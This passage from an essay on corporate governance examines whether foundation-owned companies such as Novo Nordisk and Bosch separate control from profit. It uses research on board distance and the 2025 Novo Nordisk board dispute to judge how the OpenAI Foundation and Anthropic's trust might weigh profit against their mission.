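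The results on shared board members are the most relevant to OpenAI. Companies that shared at most two members with their foundation's board earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for the rest, without adjusting for other differences. Companies that shared one or two members had higher returns than those that shared none, perhaps because a board with no link to the company knows too little about it. The OpenAI Foundation would not get the point for separation, because it shares most of its directors with the company.

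Managerial distance may work partly through the dismissal of chief executives. Each extra point of managerial distance multiplied the odds that a company changed its chief executive in a given year by about 1.6, and the link was stronger when profits were poor. A foundation's board members can probably judge an executive more impartially if they have not approved the executive's plans as company directors.

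Profits might also lead to higher scores, because profitable companies might find it easier to afford separate offices or list their shares. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this with 1998 data on 84 companies. Scores in 1998 predicted profits from 2003 to 2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. This check is not conclusive, because one year's profit is a noisy measure. The link between scores and profits also disappeared when they compared each company only with itself over time. That test is weak because the scores hardly changed in five years, but it means the finding rests on differences between companies that may also differ in other ways.

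Even if distance does raise profits, a mission-guarding body should not copy the whole list. Hansmann and Thomsen designed it to capture what makes board members think like owners. A brewery's foundation can tell from a falling share price that the brewery is doing badly. If an AI company had a share price, its guardians would see within minutes how much value a delay had wiped out, but they would have no such figure for the harm to hospitals. Separate boards and offices seem useful for any mission, unlike a stock-market listing.

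### Would these boards give up profit for the mission?

None of these studies tests whether a board kept to its mission when doing so was expensive. Average profits would be almost the same whether or not it did. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets earns 5%, or $1 billion a year. If its board gives up $200 million once in ten years to delay a dangerous product, its average annual return over the decade falls from 5% to 4.9%.

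Refusing to sell the company is the closest thing to a costly decision in this research. Hansmann and Thomsen note that Danish foundations generally can and do refuse. A foundation that turns down a bid worth $1 billion more than its shares gives up $1 billion for charity to keep the founder's company independent. But the board members lose none of their own money by refusing, and they keep a company to oversee. They would get no such benefit from voting to delay a launch. Some such bodies do try to sell, as the Hershey trustees did in 2002.

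Thomsen and David Schröder have studied environmental, social and governance scores, which are closer to a measure of social purpose. In IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen reports that foundation-owned firms in 28 countries scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional firms. A company can raise its score by publishing better policies or reporting more data, which costs little compared with holding back a profitable product.

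### Novo Nordisk's board in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation openly used its control over Novo Nordisk. It held over 25% of the company's shares but more than 70% of the votes, according to Parameter's *Novo Nordisk board resigns in power struggle with top shareholder*. The company had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, its share price had dropped by more than 40% that year, and it had just replaced its chief executive.

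The foundation and Novo Nordisk's independent directors agreed that the board needed new members but disagreed about how many. Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors* reports that the directors, led by the chairman, Helge Lund, wanted to add a few people with particular skills and otherwise keep continuity. The foundation, whose chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had once run the company, wanted a much wider renewal and complained that the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the market.

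Both positions were reasonable. A new chief executive benefits from directors who know the business, and replacing most of them at once loses much of that knowledge. But directors who had reacted slowly to a competitor might underestimate how much had to change.

On 21 October the two sides gave up trying to agree. Lund and six other independent directors said they would not stand for re-election at a meeting on 14 November, where shareholders elected new board members. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the head of the foundation's investment company and four directors elected by employees would stay. Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman to Step Down in Board Rift Over Pace of Change* (2025) reported that Sørensen would take over as chairman. The foundation had more than 70% of the votes, so the independent directors could not have won.

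The case is good evidence against the claim that a board nobody can dismiss will do nothing while its company declines. Under Denmark's code for foundations, *Anbefalinger for god fondsledelse* (2025), they should be engaged owners who help to choose company directors and vote at shareholders' meetings, and this foundation plainly was one. But it stepped in to restore the company's commercial success, and like the OpenAI Foundation, it had an institutional stake in its company's success. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether it would step in to make the company earn less.

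It also weakened the separation that Hansmann and Thomsen recommend. Sørensen, who chaired the foundation, expected to chair the company too for two or three years, including all of 2026. Danish law bars a foundation's chair from being an executive of its company, but evidently not from chairing the company's board. If the new strategy fails, the foundation's board will have to judge its own chair's work. Results in 2026 alone would be a poor guide to whether he was right, since new drugs take years to develop and Eli Lilly's products also affect sales.

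### Bosch separates the votes from the money

The German engineering group Bosch divides control and profit differently. A charitable foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes. A separate body, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93% of the votes and almost none of the capital. The Bosch family holds most of the remaining capital and votes.

| Company | Who has most control over the board | That body's share of the company's capital |
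|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Over 25% |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | Almost none |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, within limits | None |

If Bosch delayed a product and cut its dividends by €100 million, the charity would lose about €94 million and the body that holds the votes would lose almost nothing. If Novo Nordisk did the same, the foundation that holds the votes would lose some of its own income. Bosch's arrangement, much like Anthropic's trust, removes most of the institutional stake of the people in control, while still sending most of the profits to charity.

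The drawback is that if the Industrietreuhand let Bosch's managers waste money, the charity would bear most of the loss but could not vote anyone out. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace seven directors within a month partly because it held votes as well as shares.
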